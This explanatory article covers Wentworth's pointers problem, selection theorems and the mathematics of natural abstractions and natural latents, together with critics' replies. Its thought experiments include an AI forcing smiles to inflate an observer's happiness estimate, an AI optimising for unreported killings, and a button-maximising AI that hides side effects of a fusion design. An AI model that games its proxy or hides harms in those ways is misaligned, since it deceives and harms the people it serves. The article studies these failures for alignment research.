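# What the goals of selected agents are defined over: natural abstractions and the type signature of values

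## 2020: why human values seem to be about things we infer and never observe

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is any person or thing that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Theorists usually write the goal as a utility function, a rule that takes in a description of the state of the world and returns a number, which is higher for states the agent prefers. Which variables is an agent's goal about? A thermostat's goal, if it has one, is about a single temperature reading. A parent who wants her children to be happy is a harder case, because no instrument measures happiness and she has to infer it from faces and phone calls.

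The question matters for AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue what people actually want. Designers need to identify what human values take as input before they can specify what a machine must learn in order to learn those values. In 2021 the alignment researcher John Wentworth conjectured that evolution, machine-learning training and markets tend to produce agents whose goals are about natural abstractions, meaning high-level features of the world that many different minds would pick out. A difficulty he had described in 2020 motivated the conjecture.

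### An agent that values what it cannot see

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, used a deliberately simple agent as a stand-in for a human being. The agent has a world model, an internal representation of how the world works, in the form of a probability distribution over many variables X. Arrows link the variables from cause to effect. The agent picks the action a that gives the highest value of

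E[u(X) | do(A = a)]

Here u is the utility function, and E gives expected utility, which is the average of u over all the ways the world might be, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. The "do" marks an intervention, meaning that the agent considers what setting its action A to a would cause, without treating the action as evidence about whatever normally causes it. This is standard causal decision theory. Wentworth also treated the agent as cleanly separate from its surroundings, which sets aside the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it models.

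Unlike the textbook agent, Wentworth's agent never works out its whole model. The world is larger than the agent's head, so a model of it written out in full would not fit. Programmers handle infinite lists by storing a short rule that generates the entries and running it only for the entries they need, and the agent can treat its model the same way. Wentworth explained the idea at more length in a commentary on his own post for the *2020 Review* of LessWrong, the forum where the post had appeared. The agent can also calculate only the part of its utility that it needs. If u is a sum of separate terms, f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + f₃(X₃) and so on, and a decision affects only X₃, the agent can compare its options by f₃(X₃) alone. It can therefore value the happiness of a person in Mumbai whom it never thinks about.

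The other assumption matters more. Some variables in a world model are observables, which the agent can observe directly, such as the light striking an eye. Most are latent variables, or latents, which the agent infers. Trees and cars are latents, and so are the positions of the atoms in a tree, which even a perfect reasoner could not recover from a video of the tree. Human values mostly concern people, trees and cars, and rarely photon counts, so utility is mostly a function of latents.

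The mathematics doesn't require the agent to ever learn how well it did. Wentworth arrived at this point through economics, where a contract or a bet fails if nobody can tell afterwards what happened. He imagined paying someone to etch his name on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system. If a technician removed the plaque just before launch, Wentworth would mind a lot, even though he might never find out.

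### The pointers problem

A person wants her friends to be happy, and would not settle for their looking happy to her, so the inputs to her values seem to be the actual state of the world rather than her estimate of it. But the inputs cannot be the complete physical state, because people had values before anyone had heard of quantum fields. People care about high-level objects, which belong to their model of the world, and that model may be wrong about which objects exist. It is hard to see how the same input could be both the actual state of the world and something the world may not contain.

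To the agent, a latent feels like something in the world that it can learn about, rather than part of its model. In this respect a latent is like a pointer in a computer program, which holds the address of something stored elsewhere. The pointers problem is named for this similarity, and Wentworth took the name from earlier posts by the alignment researcher Abram Demski. The problem is to find which functions of which variables in the environment, or in some other world model, correspond to the latents in one agent's world model, if any do, and to say what "correspond" means precisely enough that an AI's objective could use the answer.

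Some ideas have no counterpart in the world, presumably including the idea of a perpetual motion machine. The idea of a tree is more likely to have one, because the pattern turns up in many places and has predictive power. An alien with a very different world model could still notice the pattern and discover that studying one tree gives information about others.

Designers can improve an AI's world model, but they can't choose the human's. An AI meant to help may predict badly if it adopts the human's model. If it instead relies on a better model of its own, that model may lack the variables that the human's utility function depends on. *The Pointers Problem* compares this second situation to a program learning to imitate a text-search tool without any access to text.

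In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, 50 are happy. Happy people smile with probability 0.9 and unhappy people with probability 0.3, so 45 happy people and 15 unhappy people are smiling. An observer who sees a smile should put the probability that the person is happy at 45/60, or 0.75. For someone who isn't smiling, it is 5/40, or 0.125. These probabilities add up to 50 across the crowd, which is the correct number of happy people.

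If an AI makes everyone smile without changing anything else, and the observer doesn't know, she will estimate a 0.75 probability that each person is happy. That gives 75 happy people in total, when there are still only 50. If the AI had instead made all 100 people happy, 90 of them would have smiled, and she would have estimated 90 × 0.75 + 10 × 0.125, or about 69. An AI that scores itself by her estimate therefore does better by forcing smiles than by making everyone happy. If she knew about the interference, she would return to 0.5 for each person, because a forced smile is no evidence of whether someone is happy. In the model's notation, P(happy | smile) = 0.75, but P(happy | do(smile)) = 0.5.

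### Ghosts, a hidden genocide and people one will never meet

The smile example assumes that there is a fact about who is happy. The ghost example drops this assumption: someone may value the happiness of ghosts, and want them really to be happy, in a world without any. Several readers saw no difficulty, since if there are no ghosts, the wish is idle and does no harm. Demski answered with a stronger version, in which a person's whole morality, including honesty and not murdering relatives, rests on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors. On learning that there are no ghosts, this person would not know how to go on and would not trust their first reaction. Even if an AI could predict that reaction perfectly, that would not settle whether it should act on it. This version is the important one because hardly anything people care about appears among the basic items of physics, and a machine might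 predict the world very well using quite different concepts.

In the hidden genocide example, an AI uses a sensible-sounding method to learn human values. It shows a person pictures from various possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. In one of them, a genocide is under way in a country that gets little attention. If no picture shows it, she ranks that world as high as a similar one without the genocide. If a few pictures do show mass graves, they will probably be pictures of news reports, so the AI may conclude that she objects to mass graves in the news and then optimise for killings that nobody reports.

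Wentworth found that the problem remains if the AI instead describes its possible actions and the person ranks those. She cannot compute all the consequences of an action, and her world model may get them wrong. Some actions may not fit into her model at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's. It is also unclear what "wrong" means here. We normally call a model accurate when it predicts sense data well, but this plan needs her model to be accurate about latents, and some latents may have no counterpart in the world. Even if we explain the failure in the natural way, as the AI exploiting a gap between her estimate and the true value, we assume that a true value exists.

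We may value the happiness of most people alive, even though most of us will never affect it in any way we could predict. An onlooker could not tell this from our conduct. In the sum above, a person whose decisions only ever affect X₃ will act the same whatever f₁ and f₂ are, so her choices carry no information about them. Choices reveal little more about how much we value the people we can affect. If someone has one dollar to give away and gives it to the third of several candidates, she shows that she ranks that gift highest, but not how much she cares about the others.

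Any utility function over latents can be turned into one that depends only on what the agent sees and does, by averaging out the latents using the agent's own beliefs. In the smile example, the new function would assign 0.75 to a natural smile, 0.125 to no smile and 0.5 to a smile that the agent has forced. An agent that cares about happiness and an agent that cares only about these scores will make the same choice in every situation. So no record of behaviour, however long, can show that an agent's goal is about happiness rather than about smiles and its own actions. Telling the two apart would require looking inside the agent or assuming something about how minds represent their goals.

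### Early replies

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, doubted that finding the corresponding variables would be hard. He argued that a very capable AI will understand what people mean by their words, so a person can pick out the right variables by describing them in English. The remaining difficulty is getting the AI to care about them, which Ngo suggested calling the motivation problem. For example, a person could talk with an alien until they fully agreed on what human happiness is, and the alien might still not care about it.

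Wentworth replied that even if a concept exists somewhere inside an AI, its designers don't automatically have a pointer to it. They must build a training signal that singles out that concept and nothing close to it. Suppose an AI has been trained to maximise how often a person presses a button, and the person promises to press it in exchange for a fusion power generator design. The AI may know exactly what the person has in mind and still hand over a design with side effects that the person won't notice until after pressing the button. Wentworth agreed that alignment also includes other kinds of problems, but he counted specifying what one means, well enough to build on, as part of the pointers problem. *the pointers problem distilled*, a short summary from 2022, goes further and treats the pointers problem as a restatement of outer alignment, the task of finding a training objective that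 is a good proxy for what people want.

Ngo's premise looks much more plausible now than it did in 2020, at least for ordinary requests, because language models plainly do work out what people mean. Wentworth's answer still applies, because he grants that an AI can understand this and asks how anyone would attach a goal to that understanding.

Demski accepted Wentworth's framing of the problem but disagreed about the remedy. He thought the person being helped should not want a translation between two world models that is imposed from outside. An AI that combines her utility function with its own beliefs may act on beliefs she has no reason to trust. If it thinks the moon is made of blue cheese, a perfect copy of her utility function will not fix its plans. The AI should therefore also use her prior, the beliefs she starts from before seeing evidence. Demski argued that this loses little,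 because if she has good grounds to trust the AI's model, reasoning from her prior will lead the AI to trust it too. Since human beliefs are often a mess, he meant the prior that people would endorse on reflection.

Demski used depression as an example. People speak of it as one underlying condition, but *the pointers problem distilled* repeats the point that an AI's model may contain no such variable. The AI might represent only a web of symptoms that reinforce one another. If it aimed at the variable in people's models, it could end up persuading them that depression had been cured. Demski proposed that AIs instead use models that people would judge to be good at tracking what they care about, just as a patient can believe that a good psychiatrist judges her depression better than she does. Wentworth granted much of this but still expected a general method of matching variables to exist.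 The method would report an error in cases such as ghosts, and he expected few errors in practice if natural abstractions work as he thought.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, judged the question important but not very new. She pointed to de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which described the "ontological crisis" a single agent faces when its model of what the world consists of changes. An agent trained in classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are no longer basic, or do not appear at all, the goal no longer has the inputs it was defined over. Defining the goal over sense data would avoid the crisis, because sense data stay the same through any change of model.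 De Blanc rejected this solution because people who build agents care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may tamper with.

De Blanc proposed translating the old utility function into the new model. If U assigns utilities to the states of the old model, and φ maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over old states, then U composed with φ is a utility function for the new model. To find φ, he searched for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other and predict its sense data as closely as possible. He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then discovers that there are five squares. In the best of ten runs, the search matched the ends of the two corridors and split the new middle square about evenly between the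 two inner squares of the old corridor. Only the right-hand end received utility, as one would hope. But the agent can observe when it has reached that end, so the test provides little evidence about goals that concern happiness or ghosts. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it becomes intractable for large models.

Kosoy's main criticism of Wentworth was that he gave his human a fixed world model, whereas real people are still learning. A person's model is better seen as a prior over many hypotheses, so utility must be defined for all of them. In a review of *The Pointers Problem*, she outlined a construction in which a person has an "ontological model" whose states have rewards and whose rules for how states change are only partly specified. Each detailed hypothesis about the world comes with a map ι from its states to those of the ontological model, and each detailed state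 gets the reward of the state ι maps it to. The formula has the same form as de Blanc's, but every hypothesis has its translation from the start, so the agent need not improvise one after a discovery.

Like Demski, she wanted the AI to share the person's prior. But if the person already acts almost optimally by that prior, she asked, how could an AI with the same prior do better? She answered that the AI has other ways to observe and act, including a programmable computer, which in effect gives it a richer set of hypotheses. She left open what such an agent could learn when two hypotheses predict the same observations but assign different rewards. Her construction also takes a fixed ontological model as given, so it cannot explain why an agent's goals would be about one set of high-level variables rather than another.

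## 2021: the conjecture that selection produces goals about natural abstractions

An agent's behaviour alone cannot show whether its goal is about happiness or about smiles, so telling which requires an assumption about how minds represent their goals. The process that produced the agent might supply one. If natural selection or machine-learning training favours minds built in a particular way, then people who understand that process can predict something about the minds it produces. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) proposed a research program based on this idea.

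### Type signatures and selection theorems

In programming, a function's type signature gives the kind of data it takes in and the kind it returns. For example, a function that counts the letters in a word takes text and returns a whole number. Wentworth extended the idea to agents and divided an agent's type signature into representation, interfaces and embedding. Representation covers the agent's high-level parts and the mathematical objects that describe them, such as a utility function. Interfaces are what passes between those parts and between the agent and its environment, including the inputs to the agent's goal. Embedding is how these abstract parts relate to the physical system that carries them, such as a brain.

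A selection theorem shows which type signatures a selection process favours in some broad class of environments. It can do this without mentioning selection, by showing that every strategy without a certain form does worse than some strategy that has it. If the selection process can find the better strategy, we should expect the form to appear. The Kelly criterion, a result about repeated betting, describes selection unusually directly. Gamblers who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth at each bet have the fastest long-run growth, so they end up with most of the money, whether or not anyone ought to bet that way.

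The coherence theorems are the best-known case. Suppose a gambler will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains tomorrow, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. Anyone can sell her both for $1.20, and she will get back only one dollar. To avoid sure losses of this kind, her prices must behave like probabilities and add up to 1. Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* that the usual argument from here to expected utility has two steps. The first is von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 proof that anyone who does not maximise expected utility violates certain axioms about preference. The second is the claim that people who violate the axioms will make sequences of choices that are sure to leave them worse off than they could have been.

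In terms of type signatures, the coherence theorems represent an agent as a utility function and a probability distribution, both of which take the outcomes of bets as inputs. The theorems give almost no information about embedding, because they establish only that the agent acts as if it had these parts.

Real agents often don't fit the assumptions. In a 2022 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (episode 15), Wentworth described looking for the utility function of a financial market. The theorems seemed to imply that an ideal market has one, because nobody can reliably extract free money from it, but they assume that preferences don't depend on history, and a market's preferences do. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares, and later hold 150 of each. The rate at which they will then swap Apple for Google depends on how they got there, because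 some sequences of trades leave more wealth with the traders who like Apple. Wentworth suggested letting a goal return several utilities, one for each subagent, instead of a single number.

### Bets that nobody can settle

The theorems also yield utilities only over outcomes that an agent can bet on. Wentworth (2021), in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, was surprised that economists and AI researchers cite these theorems and then write utility functions over complete states of the world, which nobody observes. He didn't think the utility functions were wrong, because human values also seem to be about unobserved things. Two people who bet on whether a stranger is happy need a way to settle the bet. If they agree to ask her, they are betting on her answer. Wentworth thought the need to settle bets on something observable was arguably the main barrier to making betting markets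 really useful.

Edouard Harris, a reader of the post, did not see the problem. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's version, the agent chooses between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each, and a theorist can list outcomes that nobody will ever observe. Wentworth replied that the probabilities then have to come from outside the theorem, and they may not be the agent's own. Harris looked for a way to derive them from consistency alone. The closest he could get was to assume ignorance and give symmetrical outcomes equal probability, but which outcomes are symmetrical depends on the problem.

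Wentworth agreed, and gave stock option prices as a more typical way to find probabilities. An analyst can use the prices of a range of options on one stock to work out the market's probability for each future share price. Many coherence theorems similarly recover an agent's probabilities from the trade-offs it accepts. Wentworth wanted to know in what sense an *E. coli* bacterium approximates an expected utility maximiser and a rock does not. If the theorist can choose the outcomes and probabilities freely, the rock can qualify too, with a utility function that favours lying still. Harris's lotteries can include a stranger's happiness, but only because the theorist put it there, so they are not evidence that the agent's goal takes that happiness as an input.

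### The natural abstraction hypothesis and the two conjectures

Wentworth proposed natural abstractions as the missing inputs. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he divided the hypothesis into three claims, which he called abstractability, human-compatibility and convergence.

Abstractability means that for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away. A gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox takes only the gear's angle of rotation. If balls bounce around a box without losing energy, chaos magnifies even a tiny uncertainty about their positions until the positions become unpredictable. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, and physicists use these quantities to describe a gas.

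Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries. Convergence concerns what happens inside a mind, so identical predictions would not establish it, because two systems could make them using quite different concepts.

Wentworth thought abstractability and human-compatibility were empirical claims, while convergence was more a matter for theorems. He planned to simulate physical systems, compute which information survives at a distance, and compare the results with human concepts and with what AI models learn from the same simulations.

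On AXRP he gave word learning as a reason to expect some convergence. A baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. But there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort all million-bit images into apples and non-apples, and a learner with no preference among them would need around 2^1,000,000 labelled images to find the right one. Babies must therefore start with some idea of which groupings are likely to have names. This is good evidence that humans share such a starting point, but weaker evidence about other kinds of minds, because humans also share a brain design.

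In October 2021 Wentworth stated two conjectures that build on the hypothesis. The first is that, under a fairly broad range of conditions, agents evolve to reason using natural abstractions. The second is that evolved agents tend to have goals whose inputs are natural abstractions from the environment, or estimates or models of them. "Evolved" covers machine-learning training as well as biology. He expected someone to find theorems for both conjectures, but he proved neither.

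The conjecture about goals does not follow from the one about reasoning. A trader may understand companies, wars and harvests through the same concepts as everyone else and still want only a higher bank balance. Richens, Everitt and Abel later proved in *General agents need world models* (2025) that an agent able to handle a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, but an agent with such a model can value any part of it.

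The words "estimates or models" also need careful reading, because the pointers problem depends on the difference between wanting people to be happy and wanting one's estimate of their happiness to be high. Wentworth's comments on AXRP suggest he meant the variable that represents happiness in the agent's model, not the agent's current estimate of that variable's value.

### Broad and robust optima

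Most existing selection theorems are about optimal behaviour, but Wentworth did not expect optimality alone to guarantee that an agent uses natural abstractions internally. On AXRP he described an agent that encrypts its inputs and decrypts its outputs, with apparent noise in between. It could behave optimally without containing anything that resembles a representation of a tree or a person. So he wanted theorems about the optima that selection processes actually find, which he expected to be broad and robust.

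An optimum is broad if small changes to the agent's parameters, such as its genes or the weights of a neural network, do little harm. Natural selection cannot reach an excellent design if every similar design is unfit, and neither can the gradual methods used to train neural networks. An optimum is robust if it survives small lasting changes in the environment. Selection works from a limited sample of situations, so it tends to favour designs that do not depend on the peculiarities of one sample.

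Wentworth hoped these properties would explain modularity, in which a system's parts affect one another through only a few channels. If many genes shape the inside of an organ and the rest of the body depends on only a few of its outputs, many mutations will not change those outputs, and the optimum will be broad. Modular systems have also evolved in simulations where the tasks varied in a modular way. If natural abstractions divide up the environment, an agent's internal parts might come to match them. Wentworth knew of no general theorem for this.

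One of Wentworth's calculations in support of modularity supports the opposite conclusion. Near a peak with two parameters x and y, performance falls by about ½(ax² + by² + 2cxy), where c measures how strongly the parameters interact. The area in which performance falls by less than a fixed amount is proportional to 1/√(ab − c²), so for fixed a and b, peaks are broader when interactions are stronger. With a = b = 1, that area is 1.67 times as large at c = 0.8 as at c = 0. Wentworth concluded that peaks are broadest when interactions are weak because he used ab − c² to measure width, but a larger value means a more sharply curved peak, so the case for modularity has to rest on the other arguments.

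Wentworth offered a further argument about goals on AXRP. Little of the information about one part of the world reaches distant parts, and an agent can affect distant things only through the features that carry across. Most of the world is far away, so an agent that optimises at a distance will mostly be concerned with natural abstractions. This plausibly explains what such an agent will pay attention to, but it does not settle what the agent's goal is about, because an agent that cared about the position of every atom in a distant city would have to work through the same few features.

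### Utility as the length of a description

Wentworth's most concrete lead on goal inputs was *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, a result he had published in February 2021 that connects goals to coding theory. An efficient code uses short descriptions for common things and longer ones for rare things, as Morse code uses one dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". If a model assigns outcome x the probability P(x), the best code for that model uses −log₂ P(x) bits to describe x.

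Any utility function u over a finite set of outcomes can serve to define such a model:

P(x) = 2^u(x) / Z

Here Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The code length for x is log₂ Z − u(x). Since log₂ Z is the same for every outcome, each extra unit of utility shortens the code by one bit. With three outcomes of utility 0, 1 and 2, Z is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7.

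| Utility | Probability in the model | Code length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/7 | 2.81 |
| 1 | 2/7 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 4/7 | 0.81 |

Expected code length is log₂ Z minus expected utility, so the action that maximises expected utility also minimises expected code length. An action that yields utility 2 three times in four and utility 0 otherwise has an expected utility of 1.5 and an expected code length of 1.31 bits. An action that guarantees a utility of 1 is worse on both measures, with an expected code length of 1.81 bits.

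P describes the world the agent is trying to bring about, not what the agent believes. A separate model predicts what each action would cause. A builder's code gives short descriptions to worlds with a finished house and long ones to worlds with a pile of lumber, so turning the lumber into a house shortens the description. Wentworth guessed that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had already had the idea. A reader, mattmacdermott, later showed that this expected code length is one term in the quantity that agents minimise in Friston's theory.

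Daniel Kokotajlo, another reader, asked how this could work for goals with no upper limit, such as making as many paperclips as possible, since no description can be shorter than zero bits. Wentworth answered that every outcome then takes infinitely many bits to describe, but the differences between outcomes remain finite, and the agent's choices depend only on those differences.

The derivation does not require anyone to observe x or settle a bet on it. The outcomes can be states of any variables in a model, including a stranger's happiness. This is why Wentworth thought the result gave the kind of goal input he expected humans to have. But x can also be photon counts or atom positions. Since the method turns every utility function into a code, it gives no reason to expect one set of inputs over another. A selection theorem would have to add that evolution or training favours agents whose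 codes describe natural abstractions.

Thomas Kwa later offered $5,000 for a proof of a related theorem that Wentworth was aiming at. Under this theorem, a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. Even a proof of it would not establish which variables the system's goals are defined over.

### What else a goal could be about

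*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (2021), by Evan Hubinger and Mark Xu, classifies goals by what they are about, which shows how many alternatives a theorem about goal inputs would have to rule out. It draws a boundary between an agent and its environment and considers goals about the environment, the agent's observations, its internal states and its actions. A machine that maximises the number of paperclips has a goal about the environment. A game-playing program that values the score it sees on the screen has a goal about its observations. Someone who values only their own pleasure has a goal about an internal state, and a robot that only wants to twitch has a goal about an action. A goal can also combine these types, as when a person tries to do the most good but refuses to lie.

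Observers usually cannot tell these goals apart from behaviour alone, just as they cannot tell a goal about happiness from one about smiles, but Hubinger and Xu suggested that they often can by preferring the simpler explanation. If Alice refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality, it is simpler to suppose that she cares about the real world than that she cares only about her observations and intensely dislikes observing herself enter the simulation. Simplicity doesn't settle the matter for a thermostat, because each temperature reading corresponds to one internal state and a goal about either is equally simple.

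Rewards have the same limitation. An agent rewarded for actions that people approve of might come to value such actions, or to value creating environments in which its actions win approval. Many agents would be optimal for the same reward, and which one emerges depends on the biases of the training process. This supports Wentworth's decision to look beyond optimality. It also makes his conjecture harder to prove, since a proof would have to show why selection favours goals about the environment, described in terms of natural abstractions, over goals about the rewards or observations that usually accompany them.

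### Two objections to looking for an agent's type

Charlie Steiner asked what stops people from modelling an agent however they like. He might describe humans as believing plain statements for one purpose and as assigning probabilities for another. He thought researchers should choose a model by what they need from it, such as being able to compare how two models rate the same possible future. Wentworth replied that the system may not fit the description they choose. For example, if a model's predictions cluster around two distant values, a single best estimate halfway between them may be a value to which the model gives almost no probability. This shows that some descriptions fit an agent badly, but several others might still fit it well, and researchers could then use Steiner's criterion to choose between them.

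DragonGod was otherwise enthusiastic about selection theorems but doubted that "agent" was the right category. In a review of *Selection Theorems*, DragonGod pointed to base language models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to act as assistants. These models are powerful products of optimisation, but they do not look much like agents. A calculator can also be treated as an agent, but doing so doesn't help predict what it will do. DragonGod proposed theorems about whatever an optimisation process produces, whether or not it is an agent.

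Wentworth uses the word "agency" more loosely than this objection assumes. On AXRP he called it a name for a cluster of concepts, including optimisation and world models, that researchers must work out together, as Newton had to do with force, mass and acceleration. Developers have since built agents out of language models. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes these agents as a learned core connected to engineered software that holds some of the control state and policies. A theorem about what training selects would apply to the core of such a system, but part of the system's goal might be in instructions that a programmer wrote.

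## 2023 to 2025: the mathematics of concepts that two minds can share

A proof that selection favours goals about natural abstractions would need a mathematical definition of a natural abstraction. Wentworth tried several before he and David Lorell settled on natural latents.

### The Telephone Theorem and resampling

Wentworth's Telephone Theorem of 2021 is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. As an example, suppose a gear sits inside a series of ever larger shells, and each shell affects those further out only through the shells in between. Let M₁ be the state of the innermost shell, M₂ the state of the next, and so on. An observer who sees only shell n can assign a probability to each possible state of the innermost shell, written P(M₁ | Mₙ). Information about M₁ cannot increase with distance or fall below zero, so it must level off. In the limit,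 observers at neighbouring shells assign the same probabilities, and the remaining information passes outward without further loss. Wentworth took this remaining information to be the abstraction.

Wentworth later proposed a definition that doesn't need the shells. It starts with a large set of variables and repeatedly picks one at random, replacing its value with a new one drawn from the probabilities that all the other variables imply. In a gear, the exact velocity of one atom is lost the first time it is resampled. The gear's speed of rotation survives because the rest of the gear still contains that information. He suggested that natural abstractions are functions of the information that survives this resampling.

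### The critiques of 2023

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner wrote out the first full proof of the Telephone Theorem in 2023 and argued that people were overinterpreting it. Wentworth had cited the theorem as a reason to think that distant parts of a large system interact only through a fairly small summary, but it doesn't guarantee that the summary is small. If each nested shell of variables copied the previous one perfectly, the theorem would still hold, and the summary would be the complete state of the innermost shell.

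They also objected that the results held only in infinite limits. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise makes it undetectable from another galaxy. A theory about what survives at infinite distance would therefore leave out the abstraction it was meant to explain.

The definitions also depended on how one divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles are either both to the left of some point or both to the right. If physicists describe them by their two positions, each position reveals which side both are on, so that information is redundant. Physicists also describe pairs of particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and in those variables the redundancy disappears.

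Another gap concerned how a mind encodes an abstraction. Some cryptographic functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even when the output contains all the information in the input. Two minds could likewise encode the same information without either being able to make sense of the other's encoding. The three critics also worried that Wentworth had published no major experiments almost two years after announcing a project to test the hypothesis.

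Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, shared Wentworth's hopes for the idea. He wanted to know whether even a superintelligence would have to use concepts like windows and trees, as it seems it would have to use the energy of a well-mixed gas. But when he worked through one of Wentworth's resampling theorems, he found that it required infinitely many variables and gave no approximation for finite cases, so it didn't cover windows, which are finite in number. If any finite set of variables could take every combination of values, however improbable, enough rounds of resampling will erase all information about their starting values.

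Soares had a similar complaint about Wentworth's generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. The theorem shows that if a small summary captures everything the data reveal about some underlying parameters, most of the data must follow a simple kind of probability distribution. It assumes that small summaries exist, but Soares wanted to know why they do.

Wentworth conceded much of this. He told Soares that the missing explanation of small summaries was "a great big gap", and he agreed with Chan, Lang and Jenner about infinite limits and encoding. Finite cases had turned out harder than he expected. He also accepted he had been overexcited when he called one claim about small summaries basically proven.

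He rejected the objection about variables, arguing that physical influences travel through space step by step, so the world is already divided into local patches, and no creature's senses blend five distant patches into a single reading. Changing how one patch is described internally does not change what it shares with the others. One critic answered that a centre of mass does combine distant variables and is still a reasonable description. Locality is a good reason to prefer some divisions, but it doesn't determine how large the patches should be or which ones to group together.

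Wentworth had run a few small experiments on networks that recognise handwritten digits. He thought polishing experiments or proofs before he had the right definitions would make the work easier to defend but would not bring him closer to the truth.

### Natural latents

The first version of the new definition appeared in *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), which presented the handling of approximation as its main advance. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, gave the fullest account. A natural latent is a latent variable Λ that satisfies two conditions over some chosen parts of the world. For two parts, X₁ and X₂, the conditions are:

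Mediation: I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε

Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

Here I is the information, in bits, that one part still gives about the other when an observer already knows Λ. H is the uncertainty about Λ, also in bits, that remains when the observer has seen only one part, and ε is the error allowed. If ε is zero, the parts are independent given Λ, and either part alone is enough to work out Λ. Earlier versions used a weaker form of redundancy, in which an observer missing any one part could still recover Λ from all the rest. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* introduced the stronger requirement that any single part be enough.

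Suppose two strings of eight random bits have the same first four bits and are otherwise unrelated. The four shared bits are an exact natural latent over the two strings. The first two bits alone would satisfy redundancy but not mediation, because the strings would still share two more bits. The whole of one string would satisfy mediation but not redundancy, because nobody could work out its last four bits from the other string.

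Temperature is the standard physical example. Measuring any moderately large chunk of a gas in equilibrium gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and the estimate is nearly the same for every such chunk. Once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give almost no further information about a distant chunk, because molecular motion is chaotic.

In the crowd from *The Pointers Problem*, happy people smile with probability 0.9 and unhappy people with probability 0.3. Suppose the two parts are glimpses of the same person on two days, and her steady happiness or unhappiness is the only link between them. Happiness satisfies mediation perfectly, but redundancy fails badly because one glimpse removes only about 0.30 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about whether she is happy. If each part is instead a set of 30 glimpses, less than 0.001 bits of uncertainty remain, and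 happiness is a very good natural latent as long as nobody forces the smiles. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations into large chunks because this usually makes the errors much smaller.

### Why any mediator determines any redund

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies mediation a mediator, and one that satisfies redundancy a redund. Their first theorem is that any mediator determines any redund over the same parts. Let Λ be a mediator and Λ′ a redund, both without error. An observer can work out Λ′ from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two answers always agree. But once Λ is fixed, X₁ and X₂ vary independently. Answers that vary independently can agree every time only if they don't vary at all, so fixing Λ also fixes Λ′. With errors, the result for two parts is

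H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where ε_med is the mediator's error and ε_red is the redund's.

In the paper's numerical example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes the median, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The median records whether heads or tails came up more often. Carol initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias is a perfect mediator, because the two batches are independent once she knows it. The median is nearly a redund, because both batches will have the same median unless the coin is close to fair. On average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median remain after Carol sees the second batch. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about that median.

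Since the first batch determines its own median exactly, one of the two redundancy errors is zero, which tightens the bound to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound is reasonably close to the true value in this example.

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund. Every other mediator therefore determines it, and it determines every other redund. This makes it the smallest variable that explains the connection between the parts and the largest that an observer can recover from each part. Two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so they are the same concept under different labels.

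### Alice and Bob

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem is that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

One direction follows at once from the first theorem. Alice's latent is a redund and Bob's is a mediator, so Bob's determines Alice's.

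The other direction also has a short proof. Bob may use any mediator, and X₁ is one, because X₂ gives no further information about X₁ once X₁ is known. So Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂. Together these give the redundancy condition, and her latent satisfies mediation by assumption. In the example of the two strings, if Alice used the whole first string as her latent and Bob used the second, he could not reconstruct her last four bits. If she uses only the four shared bits, he can always reconstruct her latent.

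The theorem makes three assumptions. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about these two parts of the world, though they may disagree about everything else. They must divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. Each must also have latents that explain all, or nearly all, of the dependence between the parts.

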